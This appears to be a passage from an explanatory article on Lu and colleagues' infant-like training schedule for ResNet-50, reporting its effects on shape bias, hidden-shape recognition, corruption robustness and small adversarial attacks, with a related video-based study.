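They trained ResNet-50 on ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. Ordinary training gave 63.0% accuracy and a shape score of 0.34. One version of the schedule raised accuracy to 65.0% and the shape score to 0.70. The version with the strongest emphasis on early vision reached a shape score of 0.90, and a balanced version reached 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. They chose the settings on a smaller dataset and used them on ecoset and ImageNet without further tuning, so they are less likely to have fitted the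 schedule to one dataset.

Blur mattered less than contrast. In this comparison, training with only the blur schedule gave a shape score of 0.41, and blur with colour gave 0.44. The contrast schedule alone gave 0.73, and all three together gave 0.85. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gap is large. According to Lu and colleagues, strong patterns tend to carry the overall structure of an object, while weak ones carry more of its texture. The weaker effect of blur here is consistent with its large effect in Wolff and colleagues' tests, because they blurred the test pictures. A network that trains on blurred pictures first can still learn texture from the later, sharp ones and use it on sharp test pictures.

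The order of the pictures also mattered. When the researchers shuffled the schedule so that blurry and sharp stages came at random times, the network chose shape less often. Ordinary data augmentation with the same degradations would therefore probably have had a smaller effect. The researchers measured shape choices in this control, so it does not show whether order affects robustness.

A high shape score can mislead, so Lu and colleagues also tested networks on pictures in which a whole scene forms the outline of an object, such as a street arranged in the shape of a cat. The network with the strongest schedule named the hidden shape in 36.2% of them, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.3% for one trained on repainted photographs. Training on repainted photographs seems to make a network prefer shape in one test without making it good at finding shape in another. The general-purpose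 models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash also did poorly, at 15.2% and 21.2%, but both are now old. Their instructions also asked for a single ImageNet category without mentioning hidden shapes, so naming something in the scene was a reasonable answer.

### Robustness after infant-like training

The balanced schedule made the network much more robust to degraded images. Lu and colleagues tested 16 types of degradation at five levels. At high levels, the network was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on noise, blur and weather, and three to four times as accurate on degradations such as JPEG compression and missing pixels. Some of the gain on blur is expected, because the network had trained on blurred pictures. But the schedule added no noise, so the gain on noise must have carried over from other changes.

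Accuracy under adversarial attack also rose, from 11% to 39% under the strongest PGD attack in the study and from 17% to 40% under FGSM. But these attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. The common limit of 4/255 is nearly 16 times as large. The results show that very small attacks do less damage, but not that the network would withstand the attacks researchers normally use. Lu and colleagues also describe tests with random noise as "black-box attacks", but these tests measure corruption robustness.

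Adversarially trained networks did well against the gradient-based attacks but worse than the infant-like network on many ordinary degradations. The infant-like network was about twice as accurate on salt-and-pepper noise and took less than a quarter of the computing time to train. A developer who expects fog and poor cameras might prefer the infant-like network, but one who expects attackers would still need adversarial training.

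*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) tested a related schedule on networks that learned from videos of objects without category labels. The videos went from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp, and kept their frames in natural order because infants see the world change smoothly. Each feature improved robustness to corrupted pictures, as did the combination. Because the networks had no labels, the benefit of infant-like input cannot depend on one-hot targets or the cross-entropy computed from them.
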